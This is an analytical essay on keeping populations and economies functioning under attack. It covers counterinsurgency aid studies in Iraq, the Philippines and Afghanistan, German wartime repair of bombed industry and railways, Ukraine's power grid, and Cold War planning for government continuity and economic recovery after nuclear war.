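Commanders should expand secured areas outwards from a safe base, such as an industrial city whose people already support the government. They should not start with the insurgents' main stronghold, although they may raid it to disrupt attacks on areas they have cleared.

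The secured area can grow faster if local forces can take over sooner. The manual gives 20 counterinsurgents per 1,000 residents as the usual minimum. At that ratio, 20,000 troops can hold an area of a million people. If training police to replace them takes five years, the troops can secure an area of another million people only every five years, however quickly the army can clear new ground.

### Tal Afar

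American and Iraqi troops cleared insurgents from Tal Afar, a city in northern Iraq, in September 2004. The troops left only a small force behind, and the insurgents came back. By early 2005 they had taken over the schools and mosques, destroyed police stations and turned the city into a base for attacks on Mosul.

*FM 3-24/MCWP 3-33.5* uses the second attempt as its model case. That summer the US 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment and Iraqi forces took control of nearby border areas and built an eight-foot earth bank around the city to force all traffic through checkpoints. Informants at some checkpoints pointed out insurgents. Troops moved civilians out of the most dangerous neighbourhoods, searched house by house, and killed or captured hundreds of fighters.

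This time the troops stayed. The authorities dismissed or prosecuted policemen who had abused residents, and recruited new ones from a wider mix of communities. Civilian agencies helped restore water, electricity, sewerage and rubbish collection, and residents could claim compensation for damage. As conditions improved, residents gave information that helped the troops find the remaining insurgents, and many families who had fled came home.

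This account comes from the military that ran the operation and appeared little more than a year later. In March 2007 a truck bomb killed about 150 people in Tal Afar, and Shia policemen murdered dozens of Sunni men in revenge. Islamic State captured the city in 2014 and held it for three years. The operation is good evidence that troops who stay can hold a city for a while and that services can return while they do, but it provides little evidence that these gains last.

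### Why services might reduce attacks

*Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) presents a theory that better services might reduce violence by persuading residents to share what they know about insurgents. In Iraq, American and government forces could stop almost any attack they knew about, but they often lacked information that residents had. As an illustration, the paper quotes a Shia sheikh who told Sunni colleagues on Tal Afar's city council in 2006 that the fighters had to come from somewhere and that "some of you know who they are."

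In the model, the government chooses how much to spend on services and on force, the rebels choose how much violence to attempt, and residents then decide whether to inform on the rebels. Let n be how strongly residents prefer rebel rule, g the value of the services they would get under the government, and v the harm that rebel violence does them while the rebels are in control. Residents inform if g + v is greater than n. The government does not know n, so raising g makes informing more likely but does not guarantee it.

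The same services achieve far less where the army is weak. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and v is 2. Raising g from 1 to 3 increases the chance that residents inform from 30% to 50%. If troops can act on 80% of what they learn, the government's chance of controlling the area rises from 24% to 40%. If they can act on only 10%, it rises from 3% to 5%.

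The theory also requires that residents would lose the services if the rebels took control. A road that would stay open under either side gives residents no reason to inform on the rebels.

Berman and colleagues tested the theory on Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008, using records of 168,730 attacks on coalition and Iraqi forces. They focused on about $3 billion of small-scale spending, nearly all from the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), which let American officers pay for local projects. Districts that received more money had more attacks, because officers spent it where there was more violence. The researchers therefore looked at changes within each district from one half-year to the next.

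| Spending | Change in attacks per 100,000 residents for each extra $1 per head |
|---|---|
| All projects, 2004–06 | No clear effect |
| All projects, 2007–08 | 1.6 fewer |
| Projects up to $50,000, 2004–08 | 5.3 fewer |
| Projects over $50,000, 2004–08 | 0.8 fewer |

Spending averaged about $10.60 per head in each half-year. At the 2007–08 rate, that would prevent about 17 attacks per 100,000 residents, while an average of 59 took place. The effect is substantial for the money but far too small to end an insurgency. The much larger reconstruction programmes outside CERP showed no similar reduction.

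Berman and colleagues think small projects did better because local officers could approve them without asking distant superiors, and so could fund what residents wanted. They explain the improvement after 2006 in much the same way. In early 2007 American troops in Baghdad began moving from large bases outside the city to more than 60 small outposts among its residents, and units elsewhere made similar changes.

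Those changes also make the result hard to interpret. More troops were arriving, and Sunni leaders in Anbar province had already begun to cooperate with the Americans in 2006. Excluding Baghdad, where most of the additional troops went, barely changed the results, so troop numbers are an unlikely explanation. But nobody assigned the money at random, and officers may have increased spending in places they expected to calm down.

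### Why projects might attract attacks

Insurgents can steal a project's money, tax its contractors or destroy it before it makes the government popular. In the backlog formula, D/(r − d), r is repair and d is new damage. The information-sharing theory implies that raising r lowers d, but raising r could increase d if insurgents sabotage projects.

The best-known evidence for sabotage comes from KALAHI-CIDSS, the Philippines' largest anti-poverty programme of the 2000s. It gave towns grants of about $6,000 per village in each round for small works that villagers chose. An average town's grant was about 15% of its annual budget. Only the poorest quarter of towns in each participating province could join.

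*Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compared towns just poor enough to qualify for the aid programme with towns that narrowly missed out. The two groups should have been otherwise alike, so any sudden difference in violence at the cut-off was probably due to the programme. It found a large increase in casualties in the towns that qualified. Insurgents started most of the additional fighting, and government forces suffered most of the losses.

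Much of the violence came in the six months before the programme began, when officials were explaining it to residents and had not yet paid any grants. Violence rose even in some towns that never took part. Programme managers told the researchers that some insurgent groups had used violence to keep towns from joining.

The 2012 draft left open whether the insurgents wanted to loot the programme or stop it. In the published version, Crost, Johnston and Felter (2014) favoured the view that they wanted to stop it. The fighting came before there was any money to steal, which supports this view, although insurgents might also fight early to control a town that is about to receive money.

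For towns near the cut-off, the Philippine study is better evidence of cause and effect than the Iraqi one, because its comparison does not depend on where officers chose to spend. It also shows that keeping projects small is not enough, since each village grant was far below the $50,000 that separated small projects from large ones in Iraq.

Felter worked on both studies. He told CISAC, a Stanford research centre, that the lesson was to plan for such attacks rather than stop aid. One way would be to send protection when officials announce a project instead of waiting until builders arrive.

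### Control of the ground, and who the insurgents are

Two studies from Afghanistan help explain why Iraq and the Philippines gave opposite results. Sexton (2016), in *Aid as a Tool against Insurgency*, used detailed records of violence and random variation in how the American military administered some of its aid. Aid reduced violence in districts that pro-government forces already controlled and increased it in contested ones. According to Sexton's supplementary material, the pattern held for most of the main project types, but education projects had no clear effect.

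This fits both theories. Where the government is in control, residents can inform on insurgents without much fear, and troops can act on what they hear. In a contested district, insurgents can still reach the project and have the most to lose if it succeeds.

*Can Development Programs Counter Insurgencies?* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Afghanistan's largest development programme, covering 500 villages in ten districts between 2007 and 2011. Half the villages could receive grants of up to $60,000 for works such as irrigation and roads. These villages had to elect councils with equal numbers of men and women to help decide how to spend the money.

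In eight interior districts, violence fell, incomes improved and support for the government rose, and these effects lasted four years. In two districts near the Pakistani border, violence increased. *Development programs in war zones* (2025), a summary from the American Economic Association, gives the researchers' explanation for the difference. Insurgents in the interior were mostly local people who depended on villagers for food, shelter and information. Many of those near the border were outsiders who could retreat into Pakistan, so they could attack projects without worrying much about what villagers thought.

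If that is right, even excellent services will do little against an opponent who does not need the population. But the claim rests on only two districts, which could share some other feature that matters. The researchers' interpretation has also changed. *Winning Hearts and Minds through Development*, an earlier paper by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov on the same trial, suggested that aid needed a minimum level of security to work. They later tested initial violence as an explanation, along with ethnicity and opium, and rejected it. Both accounts fit Sexton's results, because a district where outsiders operate freely is unlikely to be under firm government control.

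Findings in the wider literature are mostly similar. Zürcher (2017), in *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?*, reviewed 19 studies, 14 of them from within Afghanistan, Iraq, Colombia, the Philippines or India, and concluded that aid in conflict zones was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it reduced violence only where the setting was fairly secure. The studies cover six kinds of aid, from cash payments to roads, so the overall finding cannot be used to predict the effect of a particular project.

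One exception is *Aid and Conflict at the Sub National Level*, a working paper on World Bank and Chinese projects across Africa. It found that aid from both reduced deadly conflict on average, partly because lethal government violence against civilians fell. The projects were ordinary development aid, and insurgent strength was not a reason for choosing their locations.

### What happened when the troops left Afghanistan

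In 2009 and 2010 the United States sent more than 50,000 additional troops and hundreds of civilians to Afghanistan to carry out clear-hold-build. The surge could last only 18 months. According to *Stabilization* (2018), a study by the US government's inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR), gains in stabilising districts rarely lasted after foreign troops and civilians left.

The coalition had started with the most dangerous districts, against the advice of its own manual. Troops struggled to clear them and often moved on before the districts were secure, so the government tended to lose control of an old area each time it gained a new one. Afghans therefore saw few communities that had turned against the Taliban and remained safe.

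Officials tried to make up for the lack of time by spending more. After the Defense Department began to describe money as a "weapon system" in 2009, superiors often judged commanders by how much Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP) money they spent. Much of it went to communities whose politics the coalition did not understand, where it often worsened disputes, fed corruption and increased support for insurgents. The fighting made it hard to choose good projects and kept inspectors from checking the results.

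A district could also be safe for soldiers but not for the Afghan officials who were supposed to run it. Troops travelled in armoured convoys, while officials had ordinary cars and lived outside the bases. The government struggled to recruit people to work in such districts and lowered its hiring standards.

Afghan forces had to hold the districts after the troops left. One programme recruited local police from the villages they would protect, and it showed promise while American special forces trained them. It then grew from 6,500 police in 2011 to 24,000 in 2013, as foreign troops withdrew. General John Allen, a former coalition commander, told SIGAR, "We went from an end state to an end date." The programme absorbed some militias without the original checks. Insurgents overran some sites, and others fell back under strongmen's control.

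The United States had approved $144.7 billion for reconstruction by the time the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). Nearly $90 billion of that was for security forces. SIGAR identified between $26 billion and $29.2 billion of waste, fraud and abuse. That is about a fifth of the total, so preventing all of it would probably not have been enough to save the effort.

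Average income in Afghanistan rose from $117 in 2001 to a peak of $669 in 2012, largely because of foreign spending. But donor grants still equaled nearly 76% of public expenditure in 2020. Afghanistan could therefore lose many of its services when the help stopped, like the model city that relied on outside repair crews.

### A government people accept

Afghan communities were often unstable because of how the government behaved, but American planners assumed the cause was the government's absence. SIGAR quotes the British general Nick Carter as saying that Gul Agha Sherzai, the governor of Kandahar, had persuaded the coalition to attack his personal enemies by calling them Taliban, and that this drove people to join the insurgency. In the information-sharing model, a predatory governor increases n, residents' preference for rebel rule, and a new well may not offset that.

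Witnesses accused the forces of Abdul Raziq, a police commander in Kandahar, of torture and murder, yet an American general told SIGAR that there was "absolute security" wherever Raziq was in charge. The Taliban assassinated him in 2018. Fear can evidently keep an area secure for years, but it gives residents no reason to support the government once the commander is gone.

Better government need not mean many more services. SIGAR notes that the Taliban had stabilised some communities with only modest efforts at law and order, while the coalition assumed that people needed a wide range of social programmes. The evidence in Poulter (2026), a doctoral thesis at City University, also goes against the idea that aid wins Afghans over to their government. A fair court or an honest policeman might have done more for less money, though the formal courts that donors paid for were slow and corrupt.

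According to SIGAR, stabilisation worked best where government forces clearly controlled the area, some local government already existed, soldiers and civilians cooperated closely, and officials stayed in touch with residents as projects grew. But such places might have become calmer anyway. Sexton's study partly addresses this problem by using random variation in aid, so the case for establishing control first is fairly strong. The evidence that existing local government and close cooperation matter comes mainly from interviews and case studies.

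SIGAR grew more pessimistic. In 2018 it recommended attempting such missions selectively and preparing for them better, because there was no reliable alternative in areas that troops had cleared. By 2025 it warned that better technique might not save a mission based on a wrong premise. Both views are defensible. The coalition broke so many of its own rules in Afghanistan that the war was a poor test of clear-hold-build. But the method needs decades of patience from a foreign government, so it may rarely get a better test.

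Most of these studies measure attacks, which are only part of what matters to residents. They also need water, and a project that provokes some violence may still do more good than harm. But the evidence is a reason to delay large, conspicuous works until someone can protect them, and to start with repairs that crews can redo if insurgents destroy them.

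## How does an economy keep producing while it is bombed?

A country under air attack cannot stop making fuel, steel and electricity, so it has to repair its plants between raids. Germany in the Second World War is the best-documented case, largely because of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) and the roughly 200 detailed studies behind it. The Survey's staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, where they questioned surviving leaders and tracked down factory records.

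### Why German arms output rose until July 1944

German factories made more weapons as the bombing grew heavier. Output in February 1944 was 2.3 times what it had been when Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942, and by that July it was 3.3 times as high, according to the historian Adam Tooze in *The Wages of Destruction*.

One reason is that the bombing was still fairly light in 1943. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany that year, and more than three times as much in the second half of 1944. British raids on cities also tended to miss the factories, most of which were near the edges. Production usually recovered within a few weeks.

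The Survey's main explanation is slack in the economy. Much of German industry worked only one shift a day, so a factory that lost a machine could run another for longer. Households and merchants had large stocks of goods. Germany had enough workers, many of them foreign, to assign large numbers to clearing rubble and making repairs without losing much essential production. Bombs also damaged machine tools less than the buildings around them.

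Tooze's account makes it hard to believe that Germany had made little effort to mobilise its economy. War spending took 60% of its net national product in 1943, a higher share than in any other country at war. This conflicts less than it seems to with the view that Germany had spare capacity, because machines can stand idle at night while workers and steel are scarce. Germany found many of the extra workers by force, so aircraft deliveries alone are a poor measure of how successfully it adapted. By 1944 one in three people making arms for its military was a foreigner. Prisoners of the SS made an estimated 35% of what the Messerschmitt fighter plant at Regensburg counted as its own output in the summer of 1944. At least 20,000 people died in Flossenbürg and its satellite camps, which supplied some of these prisoners.

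Output rose between February and July 1944, though by somewhat less than Speer told his audience, and he had less to do with it than his ministry suggested. Aircraft accounted for two-thirds of the rise, and Speer's ministry credited this to an emergency staff it had helped set up in February. But even a simple fighter took six months to build, so much of the increase must have come from workers and engines that the air ministry had secured in 1943. Speer also padded the July total with the output expected in the first week of August.

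An output index also leaves out what the country could have made with the resources it spent on defence. Anti-aircraft guns were about 30% of all the guns Germany produced in 1944, according to *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), and radar and signals equipment for air defence took at least half of the electrical industry's arms capacity.

### Ball bearings: four months to adapt

About half of Germany's ball bearings, which were essential for building tanks and aircraft, came from plants around Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked the plants, and output in September fell to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid, on 14 October, again did severe damage. But the Americans lost 36 bombers on the first raid and 62 of 228 on the second. They could not sustain such losses, and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

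During this time, the German government gave one official unlimited power to requisition men and materials. Companies moved production to other sites, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. Meanwhile, factories drew on large stocks. Further raids followed in 1944, but production had returned to its earlier level by that autumn. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

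This succeeded, but it depended on the pause in bombing that German fighters and anti-aircraft guns had forced. Speer said after the war that continuous attacks on the bearing plants would have stopped arms production within four months.

### Synthetic fuel: repaired and bombed again

Germany had little oil of its own. It made almost all its aviation gasoline in 13 large plants that turned coal into liquid fuel. American bombers first struck them in force on 12 May 1944. Maxwell Air Force Base's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production* gives output for some of the following months:

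| Month, 1944 | Synthetic fuel, all kinds (tons) | Aviation gasoline from synthetic plants (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| April | 316,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | – |
| July | – | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

The Germans responded much as they had at Schweinfurt. They put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs, with first claim on men and materials, and he put as many as 350,000 people to work. Fuel stocks also helped. Reserves of aviation fuel were higher in May 1944 than ever before, according to 429sqn.ca's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*. But the armed forces used up nearly all their accumulated fuel in about six months. Synthetic fuel plants were hard to split up and disperse, and the underground plants that Geilenberg began were unfinished when the war ended.

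The main difference was that the bombers kept coming back. American long-range fighters now escorted them and had destroyed much of the German fighter force by the spring. The fuel shortage then weakened the defence further by forcing the air force to cut pilot training. *Strategic Bombing Campaign Impact on German Oil Production* reproduces a letter of 30 August in which Speer told Hitler that three of the most important plants had only recently restarted when raids stopped them again for some weeks. Workers at the plants had a saying that they finished rebuilding today and "tomorrow the bombers will come again".

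Leuna, near Merseburg, was the largest of these plants and had the heaviest anti-aircraft defences in Europe. Allied bombers attacked it 22 times and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. In the year from the first raid, its production averaged 9% of capacity.

*The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), which reproduces a wartime damage study, explains how inaccurate bombing could cripple the Leuna plant. Only about a tenth of the bombs fell inside the plant, and in several early raids more fell on decoy plants nearby. Leuna also had plenty of spare equipment, including 65 gas generators working side by side. But every generator needed steam, water and power, which came through pipes and cables that ran all over the site. The first raid broke steam lines in over 100 places and water lines in over 50. Crews could mend each break with ordinary labour and materials,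 but there were always more to mend.

### A model of repair between raids

The following illustration treats raids as separate events, unlike the earlier model of continuous damage and repair. Output is a share of its normal level, from 0 to 1. Raids come at intervals of T, and each removes a share d of current output. Between raids, crews close the gap to normal at a steady proportional rate, so that about 37% of the gap remains after a time τ (the repair time constant).

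Suppose output just before a raid is P. The raid cuts it to (1 − d)P, which leaves a gap of 1 − (1 − d)P. By the next raid the gap has shrunk by a factor of e^(−T/τ). If the cycle has settled down, output is then back at P, so:

P = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)P]e^(−T/τ)

Solving for P gives the peak before each raid:

P = (1 − e^(−T/τ)) / (1 − (1 − d)e^(−T/τ))

With d = 0.8, meaning that each raid destroys four-fifths of output, the results are:

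| Interval between raids | Just before a raid | Just after a raid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ/4 | 26% | 5% | 16% |
| τ/2 | 45% | 9% | 28% |
| τ | 68% | 14% | 45% |
| 3τ | 96% | 19% | 74% |

The same raid can therefore reduce output slightly or severely, depending on how soon the next one follows. Only the ratio of the interval between raids to the repair time, T/τ, matters, so a defender gains as much from halving the repair time as from doubling the interval. Peak output overstates how much a plant produces, since one that recovers to 68% of normal before every raid still averages less than half.

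The July 1944 raids on Leuna fit the general pattern. The plant had recovered to 76% of normal when bombers struck on 7 July, 40 days after the previous raid. It had reached 53% when they returned 13 days later, and 35% when they returned 8 days after that.

It fits less well later, because τ did not stay constant. Since these raids stopped production completely, forecasts from the plant's damage log imply a value for it:

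| Raid | Output just before | Forecast recovery | Implied τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1944 | 53% | 70% in 14 days | 12 days |
| 28–29 July 1944 | 35% | 50% in 90 days | 130 days |
| 24 August 1944 | 0% | 52% in 120 days | 160 days |
| 14 January 1945 | 15% | 30% in 120 days | 340 days |

The forecast recovery time, τ, jumped after raids that dropped 2,945 tons in two days, eight times as much as the week before. The raids broke pipes, damaged 17 turbogenerators and wrecked conveyors that fed coal to the boilers. The forecasts were probably optimistic. After the raid of 7 July, the forecast in the log was 80% within 14 days, but the plant had reached only 53% by the thirteenth. Still, the trend is clear enough. When an attacker returns before crews have finished, unrepaired damage builds up and the next repair takes longer. A planner who measured τ after the first few raids and assumed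 it would stay the same would have badly underestimated later recovery times.

### How dispersal made the railways more important

Moving production into many small workshops protects it from bombing because no single raid can destroy much. Germany's aircraft industry went from 27 main centres to 729 smaller plants between 1942 and 1944 (McMorrow, 2018, *Air Power's Missed Opportunity*). Messerschmitt replaced one central works at Augsburg with more than 50 sites, some about 200 miles apart. Rheinmetall-Borsig, an arms company in Düsseldorf, spread the machining of guns from one centre to 24.

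The parts then had to be transported, and Speer's efficiency drive had cleared stocks of components off factory floors to make room for production, so a late delivery could stop work. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft needs parts from 50 sites and that each delivery independently has a 99% chance of arriving on time. The chance that all 50 arrive on time is about 61%. If bombing of the railways cuts each delivery's chance to 95%, the chance that all 50 arrive on time falls to about 8%. With only five suppliers, it would be about 77%. Stocks would make late deliveries less disruptive, but Germany had been running them down.

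In September and October 1944 the Allies began bombing the railways and canals of western Germany heavily. The number of freight cars loaded each week fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 700,000 at the end of October, 550,000 just before Christmas and 214,000 in early March 1945. Bombers also drained or blocked the main canals from the Ruhr, the country's chief source of coal. By Tooze's figures, hard-coal deliveries from the Ruhr fell short by 36.5 million tons between August and January, at least six weeks of the country's normal consumption. The car maker Opel and the engine maker BMW both closed plants for lack of coal, and by spring the Rhine was running clean for the first time in generations.

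The coal shortage worsened the collapse because most locomotives burned the coal that the railways had to deliver. The railways began to confiscate coal they were carrying, but their reserves still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. In some southern districts, locomotives stood idle because no train could bring them fuel. The same thing had happened on a smaller scale in the chemical industry, where the country's largest synthetic rubber plant, at Schkopau, stopped because it relied on hydrogen from Leuna.

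The Survey calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy, and concludes that dispersal gave quick relief but eventually added to the transport problem. McMorrow faults the Allies for giving transport a lower priority as Germany came to depend on it more. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since scattered attacks on German railways before September 1944 had caused no serious deterioration, and in 1943 the Allies could carry only a fifth as many bombs at once as they could later. Even so, dispersal was a better defence against the raids of 1943 than against those of late 1944, when the Allies had changed targets.

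### Ukraine's power system since 2022

The Allies never made German power stations a main target, partly because they believed the grid could bring in electricity from undamaged areas. The Survey found that this belief was wrong. German officials had privately feared that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the power system was. The loss of 45 large stations would have removed almost 40% of the country's generating capacity.

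Russia has made Ukraine's power system a main target. It captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022, and began mass missile and drone strikes on the grid that October. In the first winter it mostly hit the substations that connect power stations to cities. From March 2024 it also hit the power stations themselves. That September the International Energy Agency warned that supply could fall 6 gigawatts short in the coming winter, roughly the output of six large nuclear reactors and about a third of the expected peak demand.

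The losses since then have been as large as the ones that prompted the warning. Delo.ua's *Україна має відновити 6,2 ГВт пошкодженої генерації до початку опалювального сезону* reports that Ukraine planned to restore 6.2 of the 9 GW of generating capacity it had lost before the heating season of 2026–27. If crews did that in about seven months, with no new damage, the repair time constant would be about six months. That is slower than at Leuna in July 1944, and the remaining repairs would probably take longer, since engineers tend to start with whatever is quickest to fix.

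Strikes continued through the summer. *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* (Helme, 2026) reports that winter resilience plans were only 47% complete on 1 September, leaving a power gap of 300 megawatts. The plans cover heat, water and railways as well as electricity, and new locomotives will not arrive before 2027. By mid-November, attacks on power stations, substations and transmission lines again threatened heating and water supplies, according to *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (Singh, 2026). Russia has also varied its methods, a danger the IEA stresses in *Ukraine’s energy system faces significant risks this winter as Russian threat evolves*.

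Spare parts are one of the tightest limits on repair. Large transformers are built to order, which often takes a year or more, so a utility that has used up its spares cannot speed up repairs by hiring more crews. Ukraine has collected second-hand equipment from other European countries, including parts of retired power stations. It also imports electricity through the European grid, which it joined in March 2022. Germany had no such help in 1944. The earlier model of continuous damage gave much better results when repairs came from outside, and Ukraine's experience seems to support this.

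Ukrinform's *Енергетика під ударами* (2026) argues that repairing power stations is no longer enough. Crews have built earth-filled barriers and concrete shelters around important equipment, which reduce the damage from a strike, and air defence can stop some missiles and drones from arriving. In the repair-interval model, average output is 45% when d = 0.8 and T = τ. Halving the repair time raises the average to 64%, while halving the damage from each strike, to d = 0.4, raises it to 68%. Protection therefore does slightly better on average, although faster repair produces a higher peak (89% against 81%). The results are too close, and the model too simple, to settle how a real government should divide its budget between repair and protection, but they suggest that a government which spends only on repair is probably missing cheaper gains.

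Ukraine has also turned to small, dispersed generation, as UNN's *Четыре года энергетической войны* (2026) describes. A gas engine in a hospital basement or a battery beside a pumping station is a small target and can keep working when the main grid fails. It also shortens the route between supply and user, which the Messerschmitt workshops lengthened. But a gas engine still needs gas, and Russia has bombed gas fields too. Solar panels avoid that problem but produce least in winter, when people need electricity most. A good test of any dispersal plan is to list what all its sites depend on, such as gas or sunlight.

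The World Bank, the Ukrainian government, the European Union and the United Nations have estimated the cost of rebuilding Ukraine over a decade five times. The estimate was $349 billion in September 2022, $411 billion in March 2023, $486 billion in February 2024, $524 billion in February 2025 and about $588 billion in February 2026. The latest assessment covers damage only up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out everything Russia has destroyed in 2026. It puts direct damage at about $195 billion and energy needs at about $91 billion, up from about $68 billion in energy needs the year before. These assessments have served donors well as a running estimate, but none could be a final count like the one made after an earthquake, because the destruction is continuing.

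### When the bombing stops

Japanese cities offer a comparison because the attacks on them ended for good. American bombers struck 66 cities in 1944 and 1945 and destroyed almost half of their buildings. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) examines whether the bombing permanently changed the relative sizes of Japan's cities.

"Bones, Bombs, and Break Points" compares each Japanese city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. If the bombing had done only temporary harm, the cities that lost many people would have grown faster afterwards until they caught up, rather than staying behind. The evidence strongly favoured catching up. A city whose population had shrunk by 10% relative to others typically regained about the same amount by 1960, after allowing for its growth before the war. Most cities were back on their earlier path within about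 15 years. In resilience terms, the sizes of Japanese cities behaved like a system with a single stable state.

Population is a limited measure of recovery. People can move back to a city that is much poorer than before, and a city's rank by population doesn't show how many people died. The result may also depend on who governs afterwards. In a similar test on Germany, published in 2004, Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm found that bombed cities in the west tended to return to their earlier path, while those in the east, under a planned economy, did not.

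The scale of destruction seems to have mattered surprisingly little in Japan once the bombing ended, and builders there had 15 years to work without being bombed again. Crews at Leuna could get steam through the pipes within days of a raid, but the plant averaged 9% of capacity because they rarely had more than a few weeks before the next one.

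## What recovery did Cold War governments plan for after a nuclear attack?

Most of Japan's bombed cities regained their populations once the attacks stopped. From the 1950s, American planners asked whether the United States could recover from a nuclear war. They studied two problems, mostly separately. The first was how to preserve a lawful government with the authority to give orders and the means to send them. The second was how to restart the economy before the survivors ran out of food.

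### Keeping a lawful government

Planners call the first aim continuity of government. Under a 1947 American law, if the president and vice president are both dead or unable to serve, power passes to the Speaker of the House, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, then the cabinet in a fixed order. One bomb on Washington could kill all of them, so the government also built places to send them. Garrett Graff's history *Raven Rock* (2017) describes a "relocation arc" of nearly 100 bunkers in the mountains from Pennsylvania to North Carolina.

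US officials also drafted emergency powers in advance. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* describes proclamations, executive orders and messages to Congress that a president could issue at once if an attack disrupted normal lawmaking. These documents have been in use since the 1950s.

Britain is much smaller than the United States, and its planners had to allow for the loss of London. They divided the country into about a dozen regions, as in the Second World War. If the central government was destroyed or could not be reached, a commissioner, usually a minister, would govern each region from a protected "regional seat of government", with almost complete power over food, labour and the courts. The locations were secret until 1963, when activists calling themselves Spies for Peace published the address of one in Berkshire. The British arrangement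 depended less than the American one on a particular person surviving, but the regions might have had trouble acting as one country again.

### Kahn's limited catastrophe

Herman Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he argued that an all-out nuclear war would be an unprecedented but limited catastrophe, and that its limits might depend heavily on what the country did beforehand. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he set out a range of "tragic but distinguishable" outcomes, in which the economy took a year to recover if 2 million Americans died, 10 years if 20 million died, and a century if 160 million died.

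The economic case came from a RAND study that Kahn directed in 1958. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987), a review for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the calculation by the economist Paul Clark. Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons of bombs completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. He calculated that output a year later would be 56% of its earlier level. Because there would also be fewer people, output per head would be about what it had been in 1929 or 1940.

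Clark then projected ten years of rebuilding. If the country kept investment constant, output would reach 89% of its pre-war level. If it held consumption down for the first five years and put the difference into new capital, output would reach 128%.

These figures came from a model with only nine sectors, which treated everything within a sector as interchangeable. More detailed models revealed more problems. In 1960, Clark and Donald Bear repeated the exercise with 44 sectors and an attack on 80 cities, and found that demand would exceed supply in 13 of the 23 manufacturing sectors. The shortage would be worst in scientific and industrial instruments, where demand would be almost twice supply. According to Hill, a later study of the aluminium industry found that even a table with 367 sectors left out some necessary supplies, such as heat-resistant brick. The prices in the table were also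 a poor guide to an input's importance, because some of the cheap inputs listed had no suitable substitute.

Kahn acknowledged that the forecast depended on optimistic assumptions, and his book lists seven. The first is a favourable political environment, which in practice means a war that has ended on terms that leave the country free to rebuild. Others include that survivors would patch things up quickly, that somebody would relieve the worst bottlenecks, and that "bourgeois" virtues such as hard work would survive.

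Herman Kahn's best precedent for recovery from a nuclear attack was the Soviet Union. He noted that it had lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt within six years, according to *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts (Wohlstetter, 2010). But those losses came over several years, and the Soviet government kept control of a large undamaged territory throughout.

### What history seemed to show

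The economist Jack Hirshleifer surveyed historical disasters for the Air Force in 1963. He wrote that the idea that survivors regress to savagery "can draw no support from the historical record" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). One of his examples was Hamburg after the firebombing of 1943 (passage reproduced in Econlib, 2011). The authorities sealed off the worst-hit part of the city and concentrated on repairing the rest. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within months the city had regained 80% of its former productivity.

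Hirshleifer's *Disaster and Recovery* also cites the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who remarked on how fast countries recover from devastation. Mill reasoned that people use up and replace most of their goods within a few years even without a disaster, so a population that survives with its skills only has to replace them somewhat faster.

Mill's argument is persuasive for a burnt city in a country that still works. Hamburg could draw on food, trains and coal from the rest of Germany, but a country that had lost 50 cities in a day would have far less help to send. The argument also requires that most people survive. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but thought that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery.

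Economies can fail while their factories are still standing, which Hirshleifer attributes to threats to property and the breakdown of money (quoted in DBx, 2021, *Quotation of the Day*). The main case is Germany after 1945, where the occupying powers kept prices close to their 1936 levels while people held far more money than there were goods to buy. Producers could not cover their costs, workers had little reason to earn wages, and much trade reverted to barter. Output rose sharply after June 1948, when the authorities replaced the currency, lifted many controls and cut taxes.

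Some American planners therefore wanted to store a new currency, called "blue money", and exchange it for the old one after an attack. Others wanted the government to direct the economy. One of them, Francis Dresch, designed a master schedule for production that would draw on information from 509 regional institutions, then abandoned it as too unwieldy for the early months. Hill agrees that the federal government would have neither the staff nor the information to run a damaged market economy. That seems right for most goods, but a market alone would probably not have fed survivors who had lost everything they could sell.

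### The race to restart production

Sidney Winter, another economist at RAND, worked out what recovery would physically require. His *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963) examines which outcomes are possible rather than forecasting one. Winter calls an economy viable if, without outside help, it can keep its workers fed and willing to work, meet fixed claims such as defence, and replace equipment that wears out. Just after an attack, it may be unable to do this. The survivors then live on stocks and must restore production before those run out.

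Suppose survivors have enough food for 12 months and get no more until production restarts. If that takes 9 months, they have 3 months of food left, but if it takes 15, they have nothing to eat for the last 3.

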